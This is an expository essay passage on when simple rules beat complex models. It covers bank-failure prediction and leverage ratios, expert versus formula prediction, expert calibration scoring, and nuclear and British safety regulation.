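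The criticism is fair, but a model that does better this way relies on someone's judgment about its inputs. Equal division also depends on judgment, because somebody has to choose the N assets. An investor who divides her money equally among the nine share funds and one bond fund she is offered will have 90% of it in shares. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy, and expected optimisation to do better with a long record, few assets and a large potential gain.

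### Predicting which banks would fail

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, a Bank of England official, told central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that their regulations had become too complicated. His paper with the economist Vasileios Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), is named after a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with over $100 billion of assets each at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as having later failed, most because they needed a government rescue. The failed banks' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

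When Haldane and Madouros turned to some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the ranking reversed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted the 442 failures, while the leverage ratio did not predict them significantly. They suggest two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets and so made the ratio a poor warning sign. Or the risks of small banks may be easier to model.

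They then tested a model with five indicators of a bank's health on random samples of the American banks. When they estimated it from 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks less accurately than any one of its indicators alone, and less accurately than assuming the same risk for every bank. With 1,000 banks it was more accurate than that assumption but still less accurate than a single measure of liquidity. Only about 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 would usually contain about five failures from which to estimate five weights. The result fits the bias-variance argument well, but it doesn't rule out that the American rule had spoiled the leverage ratio as an indicator.

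In a study first published through the Bank of England in 2014, Aikman and colleagues examined 116 large banks in 25 countries, including 42 that failed. For each of 11 indicators, they looked for the threshold that best separated the failures from the survivors. The last column below shows the percentage of failed banks that the threshold caught, minus the percentage of survivors that it wrongly flagged.

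| Indicator at the end of 2006 | Sign of danger | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | 40 points |
| Borrowing from institutions and markets | above $177 billion | 40 points |
| Loans divided by deposits | above 1.42 | 34 points |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | below 8.72% | 22 points |
| Net stable funding ratio, which weights assets and debts by how quickly they can drain away | below 1.02 | 14 points |
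| Cash and government bonds as a share of assets | below 4% | 14 points |

Because the thresholds were chosen after it was known which banks had failed, even a useless indicator would score around 15 points by luck. The leverage ratio scores far above that, while the last two indicators do not. But the share of cash and government bonds is about as simple as the leverage ratio, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the ranking.

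The risk-weighted ratio, which performed worse, was also less sophisticated than the argument suggests. In 2006 the banks in this study reported under the first Basel accord, which used a handful of risk categories. The study therefore compared a crude measure with an even cruder one, and it can't show how the banks' internal models would have performed.

### A tree for banks

Aikman and colleagues also built a fast-and-frugal tree for banks:

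1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, give the bank a red flag.
2. If not, but the market value of its shares is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, give it a red flag.
3. If it passes both tests and has less than $177 billion of borrowing from institutions and markets, give it a green flag.
4. If it has more, give it a green flag when its loans are below 1.4 times its deposits, and otherwise a red one.

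The decision tree immediately gave the Swiss bank UBS a red flag for its leverage ratio of 1.7%, although the bank looked healthy by its market value and deposits. UBS later needed a rescue. The American bank Wachovia had a leverage ratio of 5.6% and a market-based ratio of 20.4%. It borrowed heavily, but its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits, so it got a green flag. Wachovia also failed, partly because of its subprime mortgages, which the tree does not check.

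Across the sample, the tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors. The tree's extra questions are therefore worthwhile only if missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, which is probably true for a regulator deciding which banks to inspect.

Aikman and colleagues compared trees with logistic regression by using a random 70% of the banks to set up each method and the remaining 30% to test it, repeating this 1,000 times. A computer built the trees from the same indicators that the regression used. The regression did better with all four indicators, but the trees did better when one was left out. A tree with questions arranged by the researchers' own economic reasoning did slightly better than the computer's trees. The trees roughly matched the regression and would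 be easier for a bank's managers to understand, which is modest support for simple rules.

### Five years of memory

Aikman and colleagues tested internal models in a separate simulation. They took corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011, cut them into overlapping ten-year blocks and shuffled the blocks to create 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. For every year, they calculated the capital a bank would need under the first Basel accord's flat 8% requirement and under the second accord's internal-model approach. The bank estimated its default rates from the previous five years. They then counted the years in which losses exceeded capital.

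| Loans | Internal model | Flat requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Typical portfolio of a large British bank | 1% of years | none |
| B-rated loans (risky) | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| CCC- to C-rated loans (very risky) | 6.4% | 30% |

Regulators had designed the model's formula to fail in only 0.1% of years, but for the typical portfolio it failed ten times as often. Comparing the model with the fixed weights is partly unfair, because the model required only two-thirds as much capital on average. But when the researchers adjusted a slightly finer set of fixed weights to require the same capital as the model, they still did better.

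The model failed because long quiet periods separated the bursts of defaults. If each year has an independent 1-in-20 chance of being very bad, a five-year record has a 77% chance of containing no very bad years. A bank relying on such a record will hold too little capital when one comes. A separate test confirmed that the model did worse as the *tails* became fatter (extreme years became more common), even when the average and variance stayed the same. For the riskiest loans, defaults were frequent enough for a short record to be informative, and the model correctly required far more capital than the flat 8%.

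With about 20 years of data, the model's failure rate fell to the intended 0.1%. A simple floor, which kept each estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, also helped. With this floor, the model never failed on loans rated B or better, and it generally needed less capital than the fixed weights. The model with a floor therefore did better than either the model or the fixed weights alone, although no bank in the simulation was trying to manipulate its estimates.

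### One crisis, mostly the same banks

Haldane and Madouros acknowledge that their test of large banks drew on early results from Gigerenzer and Kapadia's research, which became part of the Aikman study, so the two tests are far from independent. Holding back 30% of the banks tests a rule only on other banks in the same crisis, so it can't show whether the rule would work in the next one, which might start with government bonds or a cyberattack instead of mortgages.

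The same problem arises when choosing the level of a simple rule. Basel III set the minimum leverage ratio at 3%. Haldane and Madouros calculated that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and that the largest banks would have needed over 7% to guard against failure. They derived both figures from the crisis they were trying to explain. The first Basel accord was also simple, and Aikman and colleagues say it left banks with dangerously little capital.

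Others at Jackson Hole had different doubts, according to the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*. Erkki Liikanen, then head of Finland's central bank, recalled H. L. Mencken's remark that every complex problem has an answer that is clear, simple and wrong. He asked whether the simple measures should replace risk weights or be added to them, since adding them would not make the rulebook simpler. Patrick Honohan, Ireland's central bank governor, agreed with the general direction but thought that supervisors using their discretion also follow very complex rules, though unwritten ones that banks can't game. The economist Adam Posen objected to giving supervisors more discretion because he thought the whole purpose of simple rules was to constrain them.

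Haldane conceded that he didn't know what the simplified rules should look like. He also said that he had given great weight to avoiding catastrophe and less to the everyday supply of credit, and that this balance might not suit every country.

### How to game a leverage ratio

Suppose a bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets must keep a leverage ratio of 4%. It sells $10 billion of government bonds that pay 3% and lends the money to risky companies at 7%. It earns an extra $400 million a year, and its required capital stays the same. Under a risk-weighted rule that weights the bonds at zero and the loans at 100%, the bank would need $800 million more capital.

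A bank can also raise its reported ratio by briefly reducing its assets. If it has $110 billion of assets for most of the quarter, its ratio is only 3.6%, but it can report 4% by letting $10 billion of short-term lending lapse just before the reporting date and renewing it afterwards. American banks were already making their accounts look better for reporting dates in the 19th century, and from 1869 the authorities asked for reports on surprise dates to prevent this. Averaging the ratio over every day of the quarter would have much the same effect.

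Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will try to game any rule, and that regulators can catch them more easily when the rule is simple. This seems right for the one-day trick. The switch to riskier loans is harder to stop, because a bank that makes it fully complies with the rule.

Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to put the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio on a more equal footing. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to at least 4% of its assets and at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The leverage rule requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule when the bank's average risk weight is below 50%. A bank with an average weight of 20% can therefore take on more risk without needing more capital until its average weight reaches 50%, after which any further increase requires more. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier*, tested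 combinations of such thresholds on large banks' figures from 2005 and 2006, and their results generally favour a small set of different measures over a single one.

Researchers have recently studied the drawbacks of having several rules at once. Clerc, Lecarpentier and Pouvelle (2025) studied 54 French banks from 2014 onwards and found that certain pairs of requirements, most of them involving the leverage ratio, together affected how fast banks increased their lending. Giannetti (2026) reports that the United States has lowered the extra leverage requirement for its largest banks. A study of lending can't show whether the leverage ratio still predicts failure now that regulators enforce it, and the American result from 2012 is a reason to doubt that it does.

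### Choosing before the next crisis

A car insurer sees many thousands of accidents a year, and next year's will probably resemble this year's, so a detailed model should do better than a flat premium. A regulator worried about a banking crisis has only a few past cases, which come from different financial systems and are separated by long quiet periods. By the bias-variance argument, a simple rule should do better than a detailed model there, but it may still be too inaccurate to rely on. With five cases, the simple rule in the first example has an error of 6 and the detailed model has an error of 18, and both errors may be too large. The regulator would still need a margin for error, for the same reason that engineers use safety factors.

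If banks have much to gain from low risk estimates, a regulator may prefer a fixed weight to a model that would be more accurate if banks used it honestly. But banks can exploit fixed weights too, as they did under the first Basel accord, so the regulator still needs at least a rough measure of risk.

Someone also has to judge whether the records are long enough and whether the world has changed since they began. Haldane and Madouros wanted fewer, much more experienced supervisors to make such judgments, because people learn good rules of thumb from experience. But they noted that a full crisis cycle may last 20 to 30 years, which is longer than most supervisors have worked.

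## How reliable is expert judgment?

Haldane and Madouros wanted experienced supervisors, but experience doesn't guarantee that supervisors will judge banks correctly. Researchers have been comparing experts with formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have seldom done better. Most of the comparisons involved predictions about people, such as which students will get good grades or which prisoners will reoffend.

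### 136 comparisons

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, were in their favour. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Two of them were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the count, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure, against 69%. Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists also left many doubtful cases undecided, while Burgess's count covered everyone.

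The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction *clinical* if someone weighed the evidence informally, and *statistical* if it came from a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table. He found 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the statistical method was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. But he did not yet want to generalise. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he warned that nearly all the studies were about success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and that readers knew too little about the clinicians' skill.

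*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close.

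In an earlier count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found that the formula predicted better in 64, the experts predicted better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. They counted one as better if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. Training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts regularly did better, but the eight studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common.

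In about half the studies, the experts were as good as the formula. Grove and Meehl argue that such ties should count in favor of the formula, which usually costs less. That is reasonable for a parole board that already has the facts on file, but less persuasive in a hospital, where a doctor has to examine the patient anyway.

### The same weights every time

Even a formula with crude weights can predict well. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. He used the students' entrance test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The table compares three predictions by their correlation with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

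| Source of the prediction | Correlation with later ratings | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 | 4% |
| Weights estimated from past students | 0.38 | 14% |
| Equal weights | 0.48 | 23% |

The committee's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also accepted all of these students. If it had rejected everyone it rated poorly, the remaining ratings would have been too similar to predict much. The success of equal weights over estimated ones is easier to explain, since equal weights also did better in investors' portfolios. Dawes wrote that an analyst may need 15 or 20 past cases for each variable before estimated weights do better than equal ones.

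A formula's main advantage over a person is that it applies the same weights every time. Suppose a tutor has a sensible rule for rating applicants. If she always followed it, her ratings would have a correlation of 0.5 with the students' later success. But her mood, the order of the files and one striking letter also push her ratings up or down at random. The correlation then falls to:

0.5 × σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

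Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the ratings her rule would give, and σ₂ is that of the random pushes. If the two are equal, the correlation is 0.35. A formula that copied her rule would bring it back to 0.5 without using any information she lacks.

Psychologists have built statistical copies of experts by fitting an equation to each expert's past judgments, a technique that Dawes calls *bootstrapping*. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis, and the copies did better than 26 of them. But the result can depend on how the researcher prepares the data. When Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, 77% of the officers did better than their copies. Goldberg then rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and found that 72% of the copies did better than the officers.

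Applying a rule consistently does not help if the rule is bad. A tutor who overrates applicants from famous colleges will sometimes forget to do so, but a model that copies her judgments will overrate them every time.

### Disagreement and overconfidence

If two experts disagree about the same case, at least one of them is wrong. In a study described in Meehl's book, three skilled judges read records of clients' first interviews and rated several factors in them. A crude formula that combined those ratings predicted the clients' later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. The judges' own yes-or-no predictions from the same interviews had no predictive value, and the judges didn't agree with one another. Differences like those between the seven teams at the ammonia store therefore also occur outside engineering.

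Experts also tend to be too sure of themselves. Someone is well *calibrated* if the things she considers 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Likewise, if she gives a 90% range for each of 100 pump failure rates, about 90 of the true rates should lie inside her ranges. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 professional studies in which specialists gave such ranges for quantities with known values. Fewer than a third of the specialists were statistically accurate. This finding is more relevant to risk assessment than the predictions about students, because the specialists were estimating uncertain quantities in their own fields.

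Psychologists disagree about how general these weaknesses in intuition about probability are. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, acknowledges that later experiments contradicted some of the most pessimistic findings, and that results from a few subjects may not apply to every expert. He treats the experiments as counterexamples to the idea that such intuition is generally trustworthy. Anyone relying on a particular engineer's intuition would then need evidence about that engineer's judgment on that kind of problem.

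### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best reason for ignoring a formula. Suppose an equation based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A friend who knows he broke his leg this morning should reject that estimate. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data, and applying it consistently does not correct the omission.

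A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula because it's easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most of what makes a case seem special is much weaker evidence. A student may be charming in an interview, or a plant may have an impressive new manager, but neither fact helps much in predicting grades or accidents. Since every case has some unusual detail, an expert who looks for exceptions will always find them.

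Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80% of ordinary cases. It is wrong in ten other cases, which involve "broken legs", rare and decisive facts that the formula leaves out. An expert reverses the formula's answer in those ten cases and in 90 ordinary ones that she mistakes for broken legs. The formula would have been right in 72 of those 90, and she is right in only 18. Her reversals therefore gain ten correct predictions and lose 54. She would improve on the formula only if she mistook no more than 16 ordinary cases for broken legs.

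In a study described in Meehl's book, Melton asked 14 college counsellors to predict the grades of 543 new students after interviewing each for about an hour. Eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's rank at school. The other three were slightly more accurate, but by a margin that chance could explain. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction and adjusted it tended to make it worse, though the evidence for this was borderline. Having the equation's predictions still helped the weaker counsellors enough to catch up with the better ones. Similarly, an AI system's risk score can help officials judge risk more accurately, but they can also lose accuracy by overriding it.

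The counsellors were graduate students predicting students' grades, which rarely depend on a single hidden fact. A reactor operator who smells smoke in the pump room may have noticed something that the formula leaves out and that justifies overriding it. Organisations could learn which exceptions to trust by having experts record their reasons before they depart from a formula, then counting how often each kind of reason was right.

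### Firefighters, forecasters and rare disasters

Some experts do have remarkable intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein tells of a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire from the living room of a small house. The fire didn't respond as he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in the basement. The officer was using what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, but a single story is weak evidence that such feelings are reliable, because nobody counted how often officers with the same feeling had left houses that were safe.

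Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the professional must have had a real chance to learn its regularities through long practice with feedback. The professional's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had spent years studying people who make decisions under pressure, but they found that they mostly agreed.

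A fire officer meets both conditions for much of the work. Similar houses burn in similar ways, and an officer attends many fires and usually sees within minutes whether the water is working. But if the officer orders the crew out and the floor holds, the officer may not learn whether it was sound or about to collapse. A fire in a new kind of building, or in a warehouse full of batteries, may also look familiar but behave differently.

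Weather forecasters get even better feedback. The weather is uncertain, but it follows stable patterns, and a forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day finds out 365 times a year whether it rained. If she said "30%" on 100 days and it rained on 50 of them, she knows her estimates are too low. In the 1970s, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were close to the observed frequencies. Forecasters also use computer models, so their record is evidence for judgment and models together.

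Expert judgment about rare disasters meets neither condition. Disasters come about in different ways, in designs and organisations that keep changing, so there are few recurring signs to learn, even though the physics inside a reactor is regular enough. Assessors also get hardly any feedback, since one plant's safety record provides almost no evidence of whether its risk estimate was right. Even an engineer who followed 100 reactors for 40 years would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a core melt if the risk were one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

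Strigini applies similar conditions to engineers who say a computer system will fail less than once in a billion hours. To recognise such a system from experience, an engineer would need to have seen several that were that reliable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Strigini concludes that expertise is not a solid basis for believing such a statement. He would more readily trust an expert who says a system will not be reliable enough, because that expert has probably seen projects fail in that way.

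Judgment is hard to rely on where models are weakest, because the lack of accidents that makes a model hard to check also leaves experts with nothing to learn from. But this doesn't show that the model is better. Burgess and Meehl could compare experts with formulas because the outcomes were known for thousands of people who had left prison or finished a course, and nobody can do this for core melts. A probabilistic risk assessment can at least draw on records of pump failures and other small faults, but where the records run out it depends on the same experts.

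### Experts as model builders

Defenders of judgment can reply that an expert's work is mainly to build the model and find its mistakes, and only secondarily to supply a probability. Dawes's evidence supports much of this. Experts choose the variables and know whether a higher value of each is good or bad. Burgess used expert opinion to decide which of his 21 facts were favourable. Dawes also describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then often fatal. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did. The doctors could evidently recognise the features that mattered but could not combine them into a useful overall rating.

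Strigini thinks engineers are fairly good at finding errors in a design or an analysis, because they recognise signs of trouble they have seen before. He is more doubtful that they can spot omissions. An engineer who says a fault tree is complete is relying on her memory of other fault trees and what was missing from them.

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested people's judgment with a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. They removed whole branches, such as the ignition system, and asked how likely "all other problems" were. People who saw the shortened tree should have raised that estimate by the total probability of the missing branches, but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, even though they knew about the missing causes.

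So the reply applies better to choosing variables and spotting faulty parts than to noticing what nobody has listed. Experts also still have to supply probabilities. The team that guessed how often a truck would drive off with its hose attached was building a model, and its guesses determined the result. Strigini suggests asking whether an expert has usually been right, or at least whether she can explain how she used the evidence so that someone else can check it.

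### Scoring the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed what he calls the *classical model*, a way to check experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten *seed questions* from her own field. An engineer might have to estimate how many pumps of a certain type failed last year. The expert doesn't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organisers do or will learn them later (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*).

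For each question, the expert typically gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. If she is well calibrated, then on average, out of ten seed questions, 0.5 true values will fall below her lowest number, 4.5 between her lowest and middle numbers, 4.5 between her middle and highest numbers, and 0.5 above her highest. The table shows two invented experts.

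| | Below the lowest | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. More than half of the true values lie outside Anna's 90% ranges, so she was much too confident. Ben's result is close to what we would expect from a well-calibrated expert.

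Weighting experts by calibration alone would reward an expert who made every range enormous. Cooke therefore adds an *information score*, which is higher when an expert concentrates her probability in a narrower part of the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose Anna has an information score of 2 because her ranges are narrow, while Ben has a score of 1. Anna is so badly calibrated that, even without a cut-off, her product is only about 0.004. Ben's is 0.83, so he gets more than 99% of the weight.

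The organisers then use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the method fairly demanding. Seed questions are hard to write well, and if they are too easy or too far from the real subject, the scores mean little.

To see whether the weights help, researchers compare the weighted combination with a plain average that counts every expert equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that the weighted combination did better in 32 of 33 studies, but these comparisons used the same seed questions that had determined the weights, which favours the weighted combination. A proper test would use the answers to the questions of interest, but those answers seldom become available, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test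 them on the others.

When 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights, the weighted combination's calibration score on the remaining questions was about a quarter lower than the plain average's, but its information score was about twice as high. The product of the two scores was higher for the weighted combination in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports on a separate study that asked experts about Asian carp, an invasive fish that might establish itself in Lake Erie. The weighted combination again did somewhat worse on new questions but was still better than the plain average.

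Cooke's method therefore seems worth the extra work when a decision-maker needs a narrow range, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false certainty might reasonably prefer the plain average. Both methods depend on the experts having evidence to learn from. A fire specialist can answer seed questions about how often small fires start in reactor buildings, and her score measures how well she judges small fires. There may never be enough large fires to find out whether she judges those equally well.

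## How do safety regulators combine models with judgment?

Large reactor accidents are rare, so nobody can test the risk models or the experts against many of them, but regulators still have to decide what reactor owners may do. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for a risk calculation but also enforces engineering requirements that don't depend on the result.

Many of those requirements come from a tradition older than PRA. Engineers imagine a failure, such as a burst pipe, and work out what would follow. If the consequences are unacceptable, they add backup equipment or widen the margin between normal operation and the point of failure. Apostolakis considers the common name for this approach, "deterministic", a misnomer. Engineers who add a backup are trying to make an accident less likely, though they don't calculate by how much.

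### Regulatory Guide 1.174

In 1995 the NRC's commissioners called for more use of PRA, as a complement to the traditional approach. Their staff worked out the details in a guide that first appeared in 1998. The current version, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), is better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. It covers requests to change a plant's *licensing basis*, the requirements and commitments under which the plant operates. A company may use another method if it supports the same findings. The staff expect a change to meet five principles:

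1. It complies with current regulations, unless the company is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals.
5. The company monitors the effects of the change.

The PRA mainly provides evidence for the fourth principle. The 1986 safety goals set the acceptable risk from reactors at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. To check a plant against these goals directly, analysts would have to calculate deaths, which requires further assumptions, so the guide uses two proxies. *Core-damage frequency* stands in for the risk of dying of cancer years later, and *large early release frequency* for the risk of an early death. The second proxy counts accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly, before emergency measures can protect the people nearby. The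 limits below are in events per million reactor-years.

| Region | Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | below 1 | below 0.1 | Considers it, usually without a figure for the plant's total risk |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and below 10 for large early releases |
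| I | above 10 | above 1 | Does not normally consider it |

### Three days or fourteen

Suppose a plant has a calculated core-damage frequency of 50 in a million per year. It has two backup pumps, and the operators must shut the reactor down if either pump has been out of order for three days. The company asks for fourteen days so that it can finish longer repairs without a shutdown. According to its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the change would raise the core-damage frequency by 4 in a million per year.

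The increase falls in Region II, and the new total of 54 in a million is below 100, so the request passes the test for core damage. It must also pass the test for large early releases. If one core-damage accident in ten leads to such a release, the increase in releases is 0.4 in a million and the total is 5.4, which is acceptable. If three in ten do, the increase is 1.2 and the total is 16.2, and the NRC would not normally consider the request.

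The yearly figure is also an average. If one pump is out for the full fourteen days once a year, the entire increase comes from the 11 extra days. During those days, the plant's risk runs at a yearly rate of about:

50 + 4 × 365 / 11 ≈ 183 in a million

This is more than three times the usual level. The NRC allows such temporary conditions, but a company with a longer repair time must check the state of the rest of the plant before it voluntarily takes a pump out of service.

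The NRC can still refuse a request that passes both numerical tests. Its staff consider four layers of defence in depth: a robust plant, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds in radioactive material, and plans to protect people nearby. Among other things, they ask whether the change weakens the defences against shared causes of failure. If one pump is out of service because it broke, the other may have the same fault. With a common-cause share of 5%, the chance that the second pump fails is about 5% until someone has checked it, instead of the usual 0.1%. A PRA that treated every repair as planned maintenance would leave out this increase.

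The company might offer to have workers connect a portable pump by hand during repairs. That could lower the calculated risk, but the regulator's staff might object that the plant would be relying too heavily on people instead of a built-in system.

The NRC can also refuse a proposal because it leaves too little safety margin. An event tree usually counts cooling as either sufficient or insufficient. If the remaining pump delivers only slightly more water than the reactor is estimated to need, a small error in that estimate could mean that the core melts even though the model counts the cooling as sufficient. The NRC therefore expects the plant to keep meeting engineering codes and to leave room for errors in the analysis and the data.

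Monitoring a single plant may not reveal a decline in reliability, because failures are rare. A pump that is tested monthly and fails one test in a thousand fails about once in 83 years. If the longer repair time led to careless maintenance and tripled that rate, the pump would still fail only about once in 28 years, so the plant's own log would hardly show the difference. Across 200 similar pumps, however, failures would rise from about 2.4 a year to 7.2, which an analyst could notice fairly soon. The NRC advises companies to coordinate their monitoring with industry-wide records. If nobody could detect a decline in time, the staff could refuse the change or allow it only in stages.

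The limits are also deliberately vague. The regions on the guide's chart shade into one another, and the staff examine a request more closely as it approaches a boundary. The company must show that other reasonable assumptions would not change the conclusion. But this discretion can favour the company. If its calculated increase is 12 in a million, it may argue that the model was too pessimistic or left out some benefit of the change.

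The NRC could have let companies drop every measure not needed for the legal minimum of protection. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainties and because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

### Apostolakis and his critics

Apostolakis describes this as the last stage of a slow change in attitude. Safety engineers are sceptical when PRA is introduced in their industry. Later they accept its bad news, that some failures had gone unnoticed, and eventually its good news, that some costly requirements add little to safety. In American nuclear regulation, getting from the Reactor Safety Study to the first version of the guide took about a quarter of a century.

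He insists on one condition, that independent experts review an assessment before anyone uses it in a decision. The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study is a good argument for this, although reviewers may share the analysts' assumptions.

Apostolakis defends quantitative risk assessment against the common criticism that it is useless when its results are very uncertain. He argues that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates the risk, and cites the Reactor Safety Study, which changed nuclear engineers' beliefs about core melts. This is a good answer to someone who would rely on unaided judgment instead, but it doesn't show that decision-makers will remember how uncertain the estimate is.

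Some critics say that analysts only care about the final number. He answers that experienced analysts look at the main accident scenarios and the uncertainties, and become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. Other critics say that nobody can calculate realistic probabilities for rare accidents. He answers that a well-defended system is bound to have few failures to count, so analysts have to use whatever other evidence they have.

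A newspaper complained that risk assessments leave out "one technician's unbelievable stupidity". Apostolakis replied that several trained people usually run a plant, and that the assessments also leave out unbelievable intelligence. The Browns Ferry fire involved some of both. A worker started it while looking for air leaks with a candle, and the crew then improvised a way to keep the reactor cool. One person's mistake can evidently do great damage, so having several people on the crew only partly answers the complaint.

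Apostolakis's best argument for keeping the traditional rules is his list of what probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) handles badly, which includes software failures, a poor safety culture, and errors in design and manufacturing. Engineers protect against software failures by testing programs extensively and by using different programs for the same task, neither of which requires knowing the probability of failure.

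### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain

British safety law sets a goal instead of a numerical limit. A company must reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every available precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For hazardous sites such as offshore platforms, the company presents a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case describes the hazards, the controls, and the reasons for not adding more, and the regulator can reject it.

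Using the American chart, the owner of the plant with two pumps could show the NRC that an extra risk of 4 in a million was small. ALARP would also require the owner to explain why it shouldn't install a third pump, even if the risk was already low.

Many companies answer such questions with a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a fire-fighting system costs £1 million and halves the yearly chance of a fire that would kill ten people, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths avoided is:

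10 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.01

If the company values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. The system costs 50 times as much, so the company will probably call the cost grossly disproportionate. But if the fire is 100 times more likely than estimated, the benefit is £2 million and the company should install the system. An error of that size is quite possible, given how widely the teams at the ammonia store disagreed.

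In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, the safety consultant Miller (2018) reviews the British rules for workplaces, chemical plants, offshore installations, nuclear sites and railways, and argues that they impose no duty to quantify risk. The 1992 offshore rules did, but the 2005 revision removed the requirement. Regulators' guidance still refers to numerical risks, though Miller does not consider the guidance binding.

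### The consultant who dropped the numbers

Miller stopped using quantitative assessment in safety cases after working with it for ten years. He thought it left out too many relevant variables, which narrowed the choice of precautions and often made them more expensive. In his experience it also produced no new insights and only put numbers on things engineers already understood.

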